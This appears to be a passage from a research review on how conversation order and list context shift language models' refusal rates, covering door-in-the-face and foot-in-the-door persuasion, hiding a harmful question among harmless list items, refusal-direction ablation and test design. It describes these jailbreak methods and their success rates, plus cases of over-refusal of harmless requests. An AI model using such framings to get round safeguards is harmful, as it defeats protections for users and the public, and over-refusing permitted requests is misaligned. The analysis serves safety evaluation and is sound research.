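A harmless first question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points in Jordan's pooled results. The drop was significant on seven. The other two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, complied so rarely when the request came alone that their rates could hardly fall.

The conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. Haiku 4.5 complied 29.8% of the time when asked alone, 13.8% after refusing the larger version, and 0.3% after a harmless question. Asking directly therefore worked better than the door-in-the-face technique, which appears to succeed only when compared with the harmless question. Using the harmless question as the baseline would change the conclusion for five of the nine models.

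The effect of an earlier, unrelated refusal varied by model. It raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 points on Opus 4.5, lowered it significantly on five models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, and made no significant difference on the other two.

All nine models complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated request, and the difference was significant for seven of them. We can therefore split the effect of the larger version into the effect of an unrelated refusal and the extra effect of following a larger request with a smaller version of it.

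| Change in compliance, in percentage points | Unrelated refusal | Extra for retreating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | +16.8 | +21.5 | +38.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −30.5 | +12.3 | −18.2 |

The retreat helped on both models, but the technique failed on Haiku 4.5 because its gain from the retreat was smaller than the loss from an unrelated refusal earlier in the conversation.

It is less clear whether the refusal itself caused that loss, because the unrelated request also changed the subject. Jordan notes that the experiment would need a fifth condition, an unrelated harmless question, to separate the two effects. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less than 1% of the time after either a harmless question or an unrelated refusal, so almost any earlier request may be enough to stop them from complying. Opus 5 complied four times as often after an unrelated refusal as after a harmless question.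 This is harder to explain without the refusal, although the change of subject could have contributed.

### Requests for something usable

Jordan also tested six of the models on requests from public test suites that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The technique didn't significantly raise compliance for any model. The largest gain was 4 points, for GPT-5 mini. Compliance fell by 13.3 points for Opus 5, but this could be chance because there were only 30 requests and one conversation per request in each condition.

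The drop in compliance after a harmless question also disappeared, so it isn't a general feature of conversations. Earlier refusals of unrelated requests still lowered compliance on every model with at least 20 requests.

Jordan attributes the technique's failure to what the requests ask for. The original 60 questions ask for an opinion, whereas about 92% of the refused test-suite requests that Jordan's classifiers agreed on ask for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Models that refused the opinion questions nearly always did so because they would be guessing. A model that declines to rank every advertising agency objectively can still offer a tentative opinion about one without contradicting itself, but a model that has declined to write a set of instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter set.

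Jordan tested how much the type of request matters by having 265 borderline requests for usable content rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Jordan sent each new version alone, four times, to the model that had sometimes refused the original. The model answered all four times in 263 of the 265 cases. If rewriting had made no difference, chance would have produced about 29 such cases.

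This is strong evidence that models refuse explanations much less often than usable content. The users may still not have got what they wanted, since an explanation of how a script works can't replace the script. Rewriting the requests also changed their wording, and Jordan did not test paraphrases that still asked for usable content.

The rewriting experiment also does not show why the door-in-the-face technique failed, because those conversations had no earlier request. The evidence on that point is weaker. In a comparison with one conversation per request in each condition, the technique raised compliance by 20.5 points for opinions and explanations and lowered it by 11.7 points for usable content. But when Jordan pooled 39 borderline requests for opinions or explanations from five models, the estimated gain was 6.4 points, and the true gain could have been zero.

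A separate filter stops some requests, so those refusals can't depend on the model's earlier replies. Of the 7,664 prompts that Jordan first sent to Opus 5, Anthropic's filter blocked 794 and the model itself refused 790, which Jordan counted separately.

### Starting with something small

The foot-in-the-door technique reverses the order, with an easy request first and a harder one once it has been granted. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), including Cialdini, tested this and six other persuasion techniques, such as flattery and appeals to authority, on three models.

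Meincke and colleagues asked language models for help with making regulated drugs in 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The foot-in-the-door technique, in which a milder request of the same kind and a reply granting it came before the main request, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking of techniques, because the size of each effect depended on how they had worded the technique.

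Jordan tested the same three models and reports their individual results from the earlier study, which allows a rough comparison.

| Change from asking alone, in percentage points | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| After granting a milder request (Meincke and colleagues) | +15.9 | +33.1 | +59.9 |
| After answering a harmless question (Jordan) | −29.5 | −34.5 | −10.5 |
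| After the larger version (Jordan) | −16.0 | +5.2 | −2.2 |

The effect sizes aren't comparable, because the studies used different requests and Meincke and colleagues gave credit for partial answers. But the directions can be compared. In the first two rows, the conversation already contained an answer to a related request, and compliance rose in one case and fell in the other. We therefore can't predict whether a model will answer a request just from knowing that it answered the previous one.

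The earlier answers differed in how closely they resembled the main request. A model that grants a milder request for drug-making help has already done the kind of thing the user asks for next, whereas a model that describes an advertising agency's services has not yet criticised an agency. This would explain the pattern, but Meincke and colleagues did not test a condition in which the model first answered a harmless chemistry question, so we can't tell how much of their effect depended on granting an objectionable request.

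Jordan describes the earlier compliance in their study as scripted, meaning the researchers supplied the reply instead of letting the model write it. A scripted reply may not be what the model would have written, but it is the same in every conversation. When models write their own replies, some refuse the opening request and some don't, and comparing the two groups can be badly misleading.

### Conversations that happen to open with a refusal

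Jordan's results for Opus 5 show how large the error can be. Opus 5 refused the larger version outright in only 57.5% of conversations. In the others, it usually gave at least part of the ranking. If we sort the conversations by that first reply, we get this:

| Opus 5's reply to the larger version | Compliance with the smaller question |
|---|---|
| Refused | 42.3% |
| Anything else | 97–98% |

Opus 5 answered the smaller question 29.3% of the time when it was asked alone, and more often than that in both groups. So the much lower compliance after it refused the larger version, compared with the other group, doesn't show that refusing made it less willing to answer.

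The gap exists partly because a ranking of all the agencies already contains the answer to the smaller question. The questions in the two groups also differ, because Opus 5 tended to refuse the larger version of questions that it was reluctant to answer in any form. Jordan's figures imply that Opus 5 answered the questions in the "refused" group only about 15% of the time when they were asked alone, so 42.3% is a gain of about 27 points.

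The same problem affects a result Jordan cites on persistent attempts to get harmful answers. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), Singhania and colleagues report that such attempts succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall, but in only 6.64% of those in which the model refused the first request. They conclude that the refusal makes later success harder because it stays in the conversation.

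This may be true, but the figures would look the same if the refusal had no effect. About 29% of the conversations opened with a refusal, so the success rate in the others must have been around 74%. Suppose the model is strict about the subject of 29 conversations in every 100 and lax about the rest. On strict subjects, it refuses the first request and gives a harmful answer later in 7% of cases. On lax subjects, it doesn't refuse the first request and gives a harmful answer later in 74% of cases. The first reply would then show which kind of subject the conversation is about, but deleting it wouldn't change the later answers.

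Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, also grouped conversations by the model's first reply but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 14 models requests that look harmful but have a benign purpose, and simulated users who continued the conversation in different ways. When the user explained the purpose, conversations that opened with a full refusal gained more useful information than those that opened with partial help. Both kinds ended with similar harmfulness scores. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an initial refusal gives no lasting safety advantage.

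Conversations that started with no useful information had the most room to gain some. Each conversation's harmfulness score was that of its most harmful reply, so it could rise but never fall. Here too, the requests the model refused probably differed from those it didn't. Neither study shows what would have happened if the model had given a different first reply to the same request.

Zheng and colleagues decided in advance what the user would do next, so that part of their study avoids this problem. Replies to users who explained their purpose supplied 16.4 percentage points more of the information those users needed than the model's average reply. Replies to users who objected to the refusal without adding anything new supplied 7.1 points less.

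An experimenter can measure the effect of the opening by assigning it in the same way and comparing all the conversations in each condition, whatever the model replied. Jordan's main figures measure the effect of asking for the larger version first in this way, so they include the cases in which the model didn't refuse it.

### Carry-over within a list

A numbered list can't reproduce the door-in-the-face technique, because the model reads every item before it answers the first. If a list asks the model to rank all advertising agencies and also to name the worst, the user is making both requests and hasn't retreated from the larger one. The advantage that Jordan found for the larger version on all nine models may therefore disappear in a list.

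The model's answer to one item in a list can still affect its answer to the next, as it can when requests arrive one at a time. Jordan's results suggest that refusing the first item might make one model more willing to answer the second and another model less willing.

Carry-over from earlier answers can't explain why models refuse less when requests arrive in lists. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, models often gave harmful answers even when the harmful question came first, before they had answered anything else. They did so least often when it came last, after six harmless items. If answering harmless requests made a model keep answering, the rate of harmful answers should have been highest in that position.

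The low rates in last place fit Jordan's finding that a harmless question lowers compliance with the next request. But this may be a coincidence, because that finding held only for the opinion questions, and a question in last place also has no unanswered requests after it.

Even the last item in a list differs from the last in a series of requests sent one at a time, because it was already in the model's context when the model wrote the earlier answers. Suppose a list starts with a question about sharpening knives and ends with one about opening a lock without its key, and the model refuses both. The first refusal may have led to the second, or the lock question may have made the whole list look suspicious and led the model to refuse the knife question too. Sorting replies by whether the model refused the first item can't distinguish these explanations.

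An experimenter could separate them by writing the answer to the first item herself, refusing in half of the replies and helping in the other half, and then letting the model continue. Xie and Alanwar did something similar for grading when they replaced verdicts with ones from another batch. None of the refusal experiments described here has done this with a list.

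## Whether the survey explanations fit the refusal results

Survey researchers can explain many order effects in people, and models sometimes show effects that look the same. To carry an explanation over from respondents to models, we have to accept four premises:

1. The effect has a known cause in people.
2. Models have a counterpart of that cause.
3. The counterpart would move refusals in a particular direction.
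4. Refusals in lists do move in that direction.

*Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) applies satisficing theory to both survey respondents and models, and pairs human response-order effects with position bias in models. This pairing shows that the outcomes are similar, but not that they have the same cause. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) suggests only that satisficing might have a counterpart in models with limited computation.

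An explanation can meet all four premises and still be wrong, because more than one mechanism can produce the same pattern. Kang showed this for the QQ equality.

For one harmful question among harmless ones, the main survey explanations imply different things:

| Explanation | Cause in people | What it would imply for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Saving effort | Unclear |
| Fatigue | Tiring as the questionnaire goes on | Less careful handling of late questions |
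| Memory limits | Recalling the middle of a list worst | Fewest refusals in the middle |
| Accessibility | Using what comes to mind most easily | Most refusals when the harmful question is recent |
| Inclusion/exclusion | Grouping related things together | Related harmless neighbours lower refusal most |
| Consistency | Sticking to earlier answers | Fewest refusals at the end, after a run of answers |

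### Effort, fatigue and memory

Survey respondents satisfice because thinking is tiring and they want to finish. But a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the request is, and gains nothing by stopping early.

The comparison is closer for models that can vary their effort. Some skip layers of the network to save computation. In one example from *SafeDepth* (2026), whether the model refused to write a fake news report depended on whether a single late layer ran. Models with a reasoning mode can also think for longer, and Qwen gave fewer harmful answers in lists with that mode on. But the three open models in the main list experiment skip no layers and ran without extended reasoning, so a change in effort can't explain why they refused a question alone and answered it in a list.

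Satisficing also doesn't predict whether refusals would be more or less common in lists. Declining the whole list in one sentence would take the least work, and would make refusals more common. But it is also easy to keep answering in the same format, which would make them rarer.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers another explanation for order effects when a model has to choose between two options. Some models kept picking "A" whichever option it stood for, and averaging over both orders gave a better prediction of their other choices. The study concludes that models have learned to express indifference by picking the same letter each time. This might apply to borderline requests, but not to the harmful questions in the list experiments. The models almost never gave harmful answers to those questions when they were asked alone, so they don't seem to have been indifferent.

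Fatigue has no obvious counterpart in a model, since its weights don't change as it works through a list. The input does get longer, but Kim and colleagues found that neither adding irrelevant padding nor increasing the number of questions from 12 to 90 made harmful answers more common. Late questions also got fewer harmful answers than early ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the model became careless.

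The explanation based on memory limits fails for simpler reasons. The whole list stays in the model's input, and a model that answers a question in detail has evidently not lost track of it. People recall the middle of a list worst, but the models' harmful answers did not peak there.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the models were neglecting the harmful question. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it writes each new one, and researchers can measure how much weight it gives each part of the input. In many other attacks, models give less attention to the harmful words when the attack succeeds. But with the lists, models gave the harmful question more attention when they answered it than when the attack failed.

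This counts against distraction, but it doesn't show that attention to a question makes refusal less likely. Kim and colleagues measured attention while the model was writing its reply to the harmful question, so the extra attention could be a result of answering. A model needs the details of a question to answer it, but hardly needs them to write "I'm sorry, I can't help with that".

### Harm recognised, then answered

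A model that retains the question may still fail to recognise it as harmful. Kim and colleagues tested for this using probes. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, in this case whether a prompt is harmful.

Kim and colleagues trained two probes on one layer of Llama 3.1, using 520 harmful and 520 harmless single prompts. One read the activations at the last token of the harmful question, and the other read them at the end of the whole input. At the harmful question, the probe gave a probability of harm of 0.907. At the end of the list, the probability depended on the number of questions:

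| Questions in the list | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm at the end | 0.846 | 0.669 | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.171 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the harmful question where it appears, but that this signal fades before the point that governs refusal. The representation at the end of the list has to cover all ten questions, nine of which are harmless, so a low score there isn't necessarily a mistake. It becomes a problem if the model uses that representation to decide whether to refuse a single question.

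#### The refusal direction

A second measurement comes closer to refusal itself. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The difference r is a direction in activation space. They calculated it at several layers and token positions and kept the version that best controlled refusal. In 13 open chat models, erasing this direction made the models answer most of the harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

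Kim and colleagues compared this direction with the activations h at the end of the list:

$$\text{refusal score} = \frac{r \cdot h}{\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert}$$

The score is highest when the activations point the same way as r. It fell steadily as the number of harmless questions grew, and it fell further with unrelated maths problems than with questions on the harmful subject.

Later work makes the refusal direction harder to interpret. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that independently control refusal, and whole regions in which every direction controls it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models refuse for different reasons, such as safety or missing information. The refusal directions differed between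 sets, but adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way, and the choice mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on prompts that models declined for other reasons.

A low score on one direction therefore doesn't rule out every kind of refusal. It is more informative for the explicitly harmful questions that Kim and colleagues used than it would be for borderline requests, which a model may decline for other reasons.

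#### Two signals that are hard to separate

Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate inside models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for each. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction made it refuse, usually without changing its answer when asked whether the instruction could cause harm. An online summary of the paper places the harm signal at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal signal at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. Deleting those closing tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions.

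This fits what Kim and colleagues found, but it also makes their second probe harder to interpret. The probe was trained on single prompts, and models refuse nearly all the harmful ones and answer nearly all the harmless ones. At the end of the input, the probe could therefore be detecting the coming refusal instead of the harm. If so, its falling score would reflect the loss of refusal without explaining it.

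The first probe has a different weakness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on several models, including Llama 3.1, and drew prompts from the same two sources as Kim and colleagues. They then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama probe correctly classified only 20.6% of these rewritten prompts as harmless, but 96.0% once they were rephrased. It had largely learned the phrasing of harmful prompts. The score of 0.907 at the harmful question may therefore reflect only how the question is phrased.

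Qwen's written reasoning is better evidence that models recognise harm and answer anyway, because it called the question unsafe before the answer. This also happens outside lists. In *SafeDepth*, 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced an internal signal of danger and still got a harmful answer. A list may make models more likely to answer requests they recognise as harmful, which they sometimes do already.

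*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that a model that no longer recognises harm needs more or better safety data, while one that recognises harm but fails to use that recognition needs the later step repaired. Refusal rates are the same in both cases, so the study tried to separate them with its own probe, but it withdrew the result.

### Recent items count for more

Accessibility is the survey explanation with the most plausible counterpart in language models. People base judgments on whatever comes to mind most easily, and a model's decision may depend most on information that is strongly represented when it decides.

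*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate websites. In its harmful tasks, a fact about a person should have stopped the agent from confirming a form. Researchers showed models the pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. The models could state the recorded fact correctly in 84–95% of tasks. At the moment of confirming, they said to stop in 29–45% of the harmful tasks if the fact was on the record in front of them, but in only 2–14% if they had read it several screens earlier, although it was still available.

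This could explain why models refuse a harmful question more often when it comes last in a list. The last question is closest to the end of the input, where the refusal signal seems to form. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations at the token just before the reply varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four open models, far fewer than at tokens within the request. That may be too few to represent twelve requests separately, and the nearest one might influence refusal most. But Reblitz-Richardson studied single requests, and even then the models differed. OLMo's refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm, while Llama's drew on broader moral content.

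The explanation only works if refusal is determined before the model starts writing. By the time the model reaches the last question, the most recent text is its own harmless answers, which ought to make refusal less likely. Kim and colleagues measured both the end-of-list probability and the refusal score before the model had written anything, so neither measurement shows what happens when it starts on a late question. Nobody has yet shown where in a list refusal is determined.

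The result is a recency effect only in that the last question has the highest refusal rate. Even then, it only loosely matches how people answer surveys, because the models received text, and people who read their options tend to favor the earlier ones (primacy).

### Neighbours that ought to matter more

The neighbour results look like assimilation, since adding harmless questions lowers refusal and adding a second harmful one raises it again. Refusal was already saturated before the first change, so it could only fall, but the second change could have moved it either way.

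The inclusion/exclusion model explains assimilation by grouping, so a harmful question should look more innocent alongside harmless questions on the same subject than alongside maths problems. But the maths problems had the larger effect in all three models that Kim and colleagues tested.

A defender of the theory could reply that the related questions may have looked suspicious themselves, but this reply drops the theory's distinctive claim, that the effect depends on whether the model groups those questions with the harmful one. If only their own suspiciousness matters, a simple average would explain the results just as well.

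Averaging also fits the internal measurements. When Kim and colleagues plotted the activations at the end of the input, the average for lists moved away from harmful prompts and towards harmless ones as they added questions. If maths problems lie further from harmful prompts than related questions do, they should pull the average further. Averaging alone can't explain why refusals depend on the order of the questions, because reordering them doesn't change their average. A weighted average in which later questions count for more would fit both results, but it is a hypothesis made after seeing them.

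### Consistency with earlier answers

There is now direct evidence that models have a counterpart to the consistency effect seen in surveys. Armstrong (2026, *Written Once, Read Differently*) asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong filled in the first answer as "Yes" or "No", changing nothing else, and measured how much this shifted the model's answer to the second question.

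In every model, the first answer affected the second through a single activation direction shared by all topics. Erasing that direction left at most 17% of the effect. No one instructed the models to be consistent or pressed them to agree.

But the effect was often towards inconsistency. Armstrong pushed the activations a fixed distance along the direction and recorded how often the second answer moved the opposite way. This happened for 0–21% of questions in three base models and for 14–49% in versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model Kang tested, it happened for 96%. Changing only the system prompt reversed how that model used the direction.

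So models do have a mechanism that links one answer to the next, but its effect can go in either direction. This agrees with the door-in-the-face results, in which an unrelated refusal raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others. Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy stated in its last refusal, and that on some models a modest request also looks reasonable by contrast with an extreme one. Jordan inferred both ideas from behaviour alone. One possible sign of such a policy is a refusal that ends by offering something smaller. The later request succeeded more often when the offer already covered it, but this association disappeared once Jordan controlled for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

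In the lists, consistency gets the direction wrong, because models gave the fewest harmful answers after the longest run of earlier answers.

### An explanation from training

Kim and colleagues propose that training gives models too little reason to refuse within a list, a possible cause with no equivalent in survey research. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a separate model that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Kim and colleagues gave four public reward models three replies to the same list: one that refused everything, one that refused only the harmful question and one that answered everything.

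As the list grew, the advantage of both safe replies over the fully compliant one shrank. Beyond a certain length, all four reward models scored answering everything above refusing everything.

That last result may be defensible, since a reply that refuses eleven sums to avoid one harmful answer isn't much use. The shrinking advantage of selective refusal is more worrying. Part of the shrinkage may be arithmetic, because the two replies differ in one answer out of three in a short list and one out of twelve in a longer one. Adding a second harmful question doubles the difference, and the advantage did grow. But the advantage was also larger when the harmful question came last, which the share of differing text can't explain. The scores matched the refusals in both respects. This evidence is indirect, because developers hadn't used these reward models to train the tested models.

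Kim and colleagues then retrained two models on 500 lists of five questions, each with one harmful question at a random position. Imitation training (supervised fine-tuning) showed the model only the ideal reply. Preference training (direct preference optimisation) taught it to favour a safe reply over an unsafe one.

| Harmful answers in lists of twelve, JailbreakBench | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
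| Before retraining | 41.3% | 28.3% |
| After imitation training | 23.8% | 10.0% |
| After preference training | 0.5% | 0.3% |

They think this confirms that weak preferences were the core problem, because merely showing the models more lists helped much less. That inference is too strong, because enough training to refuse harmful questions might work whatever had weakened refusal. Preference training also shows the model a bad reply to avoid, which imitation training doesn't.

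If the models had been unable to keep track of twelve questions, training on 500 short lists shouldn't have fixed the problem so completely. Llama needed only two passes through the examples and Phi-4 only one, and both still solved maths problems in lists about as well as before. A little training could change whatever caused the failures, unlike a limit on human memory.

The models' refusal scores for lists rose from 0.147 before preference training to 0.404 after it, on a scale where 0 is typical of a harmless prompt and 1 of a harmful one. Harmful answers almost disappeared, even though the lists still scored closer to harmless prompts than to harmful ones. The score is related to refusal in lists, but no fixed value separates the lists with refusals from those without.

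### Keeping or dropping the survey terms

None of the survey explanations satisfies all four premises without extra assumptions. Terms such as primacy and assimilation might still be worth keeping, because survey researchers never tied them to one cause. Primacy comes from rehearsal in a memory experiment and from settling for an early option in a printed questionnaire. Assimilation can come from grouping two politicians together or from wanting to treat two countries alike. Each term describes which way an answer moved, and psychologists still use it while disagreeing about why. Using the terms this way doesn't commit us to any claim about what happens inside a model. It also encourages useful habits, such as asking what the answer would have been without the context.

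The argument for dropping the terms is that readers won't take them so neutrally. Someone who hears that a model shows recency will probably think of memory, and someone who reads that it satisfices may try to make the task shorter or easier, although the remedy that worked for lists was retraining. The terms also lead readers to expect models to be biased in the same direction as people, which they often aren't. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a test by Braun with 37,975 variations of questions in three languages. In English the models leaned towards "No", whereas people tend to agree with whatever a survey asks them.

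"Assimilation" and "contrast" seem worth keeping, because they are defined in terms of refusal rates and no everyday word means the same thing. "Satisficing" and "fatigue" name causes, and should be dropped unless someone finds those causes in models. "Recency" has little advantage over "the model refused the question more often when it came last", which can't be mistaken for a claim about influence on the other questions.

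### When context is evidence

All these terms come from research on bias, so they can suggest that a context effect is an error. Kim and colleagues hold that models should refuse a harmful question regardless of the harmless ones around it. That is right for their test questions. A request for a step-by-step guide to blackmailing someone with deepfake videos is just as harmful when it is listed with eleven arithmetic problems.

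Many requests aren't like that, and the user's other requests may show what they want. Survey respondents also use context to work out what a question is asking for. The people who had just reported on their marriage, and then took "life" to mean everything else, were making a sensible guess about what the researcher wanted to know.

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much the neighbours should matter. If B is a bad purpose, G a good one and C the neighbours, then for a given request

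$$\frac{P(B \mid C)}{P(G \mid C)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(C \mid B)}{P(C \mid G)}$$

The last fraction measures how much more likely someone with a bad purpose is to include those neighbours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten people who ask how to open a lock without its key intend to break in.

| Neighbours of the lock question | How much likelier with a bad purpose | Chance of a bad purpose |
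|---|---|---|
| Baking questions | equally likely | 10% |
| When the people next door go on holiday, how to silence their alarm | 20 times | 69% |
| What a locksmith charges, how to replace a lost key | one fifth as likely | 2% |

A model that refused the lock question more often in the second list than in the first would be using evidence well. If it refused less often merely because of the baking questions, it would be making an error, since someone planning a burglary could also ask about baking.

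Harmless neighbours deserve less trust than the table suggests, because a user who knows how the model works can easily add them, as a burglar might by asking about locksmiths' prices. Harmful neighbours are harder to dismiss, since few people would add them to make an innocent request look better. A model should therefore let harmful neighbours raise refusal more readily than it lets harmless ones lower it. In the list experiments, however, eleven unrelated questions were enough to overturn refusals that had been almost certain.

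The reasoning also limits when a harmful request can justify refusing others in the same list. A harmful request can change the likely purpose of a question about locks, but a sum has no dangerous use, so refusing it because of a harmful request nearby is an error whatever the user intends.

Too little sensitivity to context is also a failure. Each harmful task in *SEAM* had a harmless counterpart, so the model had to use the recorded fact to tell the two apart. Models without a reasoning mode read the fact but used it poorly. When researchers showed them the pages and asked what to do, the models said to stop in 62–73% of the harmful tasks but also in 38–44% of the harmless ones.

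Position effects are harder to defend than neighbour effects. Moving the lock question from first place to last doesn't change what the user is asking for, so the likely purpose normally stays the same. The exception is a list whose order matters, such as the steps of a plan.

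## Designing refusal tests that randomise and control order

If a model's refusals depend on where a request appears and what surrounds it, the request has no single refusal rate. An experimenter therefore has to choose which rate to measure before ordering the items. It might be the rate when the request is sent alone, the average over the lists people are likely to send, or the rate in the worst position.

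Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses a borderline request 60% of the time when it is asked alone, and at these rates in a list of six:

| Place in the list | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 35% |

A developer who wants to compare the model with published tests of single prompts needs the 60% refusal rate. A company that sends requests in lists of six, in no particular order, needs the 35% rate. Someone worried about attackers needs the 20% rate, because an attacker can put a harmful request first. For harmless requests, the worst position is last, where the model refuses 55% of them.

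Randomising the order gives each request's average refusal rate across positions, which makes comparisons between requests fair. If two requests have the same rates at each position, but the experimenter always puts one first and the other last, she will measure 20% and 55% and think the requests are very different. With random orders, she will measure about 35% for both. She still won't measure the 60% rate for a request outside a list, because shuffling only changes its position within the list.

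When a test estimates the refusal rate at each position in a list, the lowest estimate tends to be too low because of noise. If the true rate were 35% at all six positions in a list and the tester collected 100 replies for each, the lowest of the six estimates would still average about 29%. The tester should use one set of replies to find the position with the lowest rate and a new set to measure the rate there.

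The test designer also has to decide which requests the result is about. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a 2026 guide to evaluation statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain, because a different sample of questions could have given a different result. Two models' refusal rates, like their accuracies, can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

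### A fresh start for every request

An experimenter can ask a model every item alone, as many times as she likes, because the model can start again in a new conversation. A survey researcher can get an answer free of context by asking a question first, but only once per respondent, because the respondent will remember the question.

Jordan ran every trial as a new conversation with the same system prompt. Kang also recomputed each probability from the full text of the conversation, without reusing stored calculations from earlier conversations. The software by Kreutner and colleagues makes the baseline easy to add, since changing one function switches it from lists to single items.

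The baseline has to include the same instructions as the list. If an instruction might affect refusal, the experimenter should also run both the baseline and the list without it, including the plain list that Kim and colleagues left out.

### What carries over from survey design

Survey researchers have several ways of dealing with order, and models change the value of each.

The simplest design is the split ballot, in which a random half of the respondents gets each version of a questionnaire. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from October 2003, when 37% of Americans favoured giving gay and lesbian couples the legal rights of married couples through a separate agreement if they had not just been asked about same-sex marriage, and 45% did if they had. The comparison relies on the two groups being alike. With a model, the experimenter can give the same item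 in both versions and compare each item with itself.

Randomising the order of requests can also be used in refusal tests, with the limits described above. It spreads order effects over the items rather than removing them, as Pew Research Center notes about surveys. The spread is even only on average, so a small test can be unbalanced. In 12 random orders of six items, a given item comes first twice on average, but there is an 11% chance that it never comes first.

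Randomising also lets the experimenter check whether a conclusion holds in every position. In a poll about reducing the US budget deficit, Pew Research Center found that question order mattered, but that protecting Social Security and Medicare ranked higher whether people heard it first, second or third. Experimenters could use the same check when they claim that one model refuses more than another. Some lists shouldn't be shuffled because their order carries meaning, such as the steps in a plan. Pollsters keep options that run from "excellent" to "poor" in order, or reverse them, for the same reason.

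Rotation moves the first item to the end to make each new list. This guarantees balanced positions, which random order achieves only on average, but it keeps the same items next to each other.

Buffer items are unrelated questions that separate two related ones. They work poorly in lists because they are neighbouring items themselves, and adding harmless neighbours lowered refusal in the tests by Kim and colleagues. Adding buffers to only one condition therefore changes the treatment. If an experimenter needs buffers, every condition should have the same number.

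A test designer should ignore the common advice to open a questionnaire with a few easy questions. A harmless opening question lowered compliance in all nine models that Jordan tested with requests for opinions.

Separate presentation, which in a web survey means one question per screen, works better for models than for people, because a new conversation removes the earlier request completely, whereas survey respondents can remember earlier screens. Sending the requests one per turn in the same conversation isn't separate presentation, since the earlier turns are still there. Researchers can apply Jones's design, which crossed two orders with two formats, directly to models to test whether an order effect appears in sequences but not in lists.

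### When swapping the order isn't enough

Even when the order is balanced, an item can still be tied to another factor. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) had Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, read two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and choose one of the words. If the newer document always recommends "Waterfall", swapping the documents can't show whether the model chose "Waterfall" because the newer document recommended it or because the model favours that word anyway. Fitch therefore used four versions for each pair of words.

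| Version | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | older, Agile | newer, Waterfall |
| 2 | newer, Waterfall | older, Agile |
| 3 | older, Waterfall | newer, Agile |
| 4 | newer, Agile | older, Waterfall |

Let e with a subscript stand for how strongly the model leans towards "Waterfall" in each version. The position effect is then

$$\frac{e_1 - e_2 - e_3 + e_4}{4}$$

"Waterfall" comes last in versions 1 and 4 and first in versions 2 and 3. The newer document recommends it in one version of each pair, so the effect of being newer cancels out. Any general preference for the word also cancels out, because it is the same in all four versions.

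Shuffling the order of each list doesn't control for which questions appear together. If a question about locks always appears with baking questions and a question about passwords always appears with questions about alarms, a difference in refusal could come from the test questions or from the other questions in their lists. To separate the two effects, each test question has to appear with each set of other questions.

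Fitch also varied the wording of the documents in ten ways. The model favoured the first document every time, but how strongly depended on the wording. The odds of choosing a word were between 1.4 and 5.9 times higher when it came first than when it came last. These results come from one model and 13 pairs of words, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single template when measuring a position effect.

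### Balancing six items

Six items can appear in 720 orders. Testing all of them is possible but rarely worthwhile. Rotation needs only six lists (ABCDEF, BCDEFA, CDEFAB and so on), and each item appears once in each position. However, B directly follows A in five of the six lists and never directly follows any other item. If A is a request that makes the model more cautious, the model may refuse B more often for that reason, and the experimenter would mistake this for a property of B.

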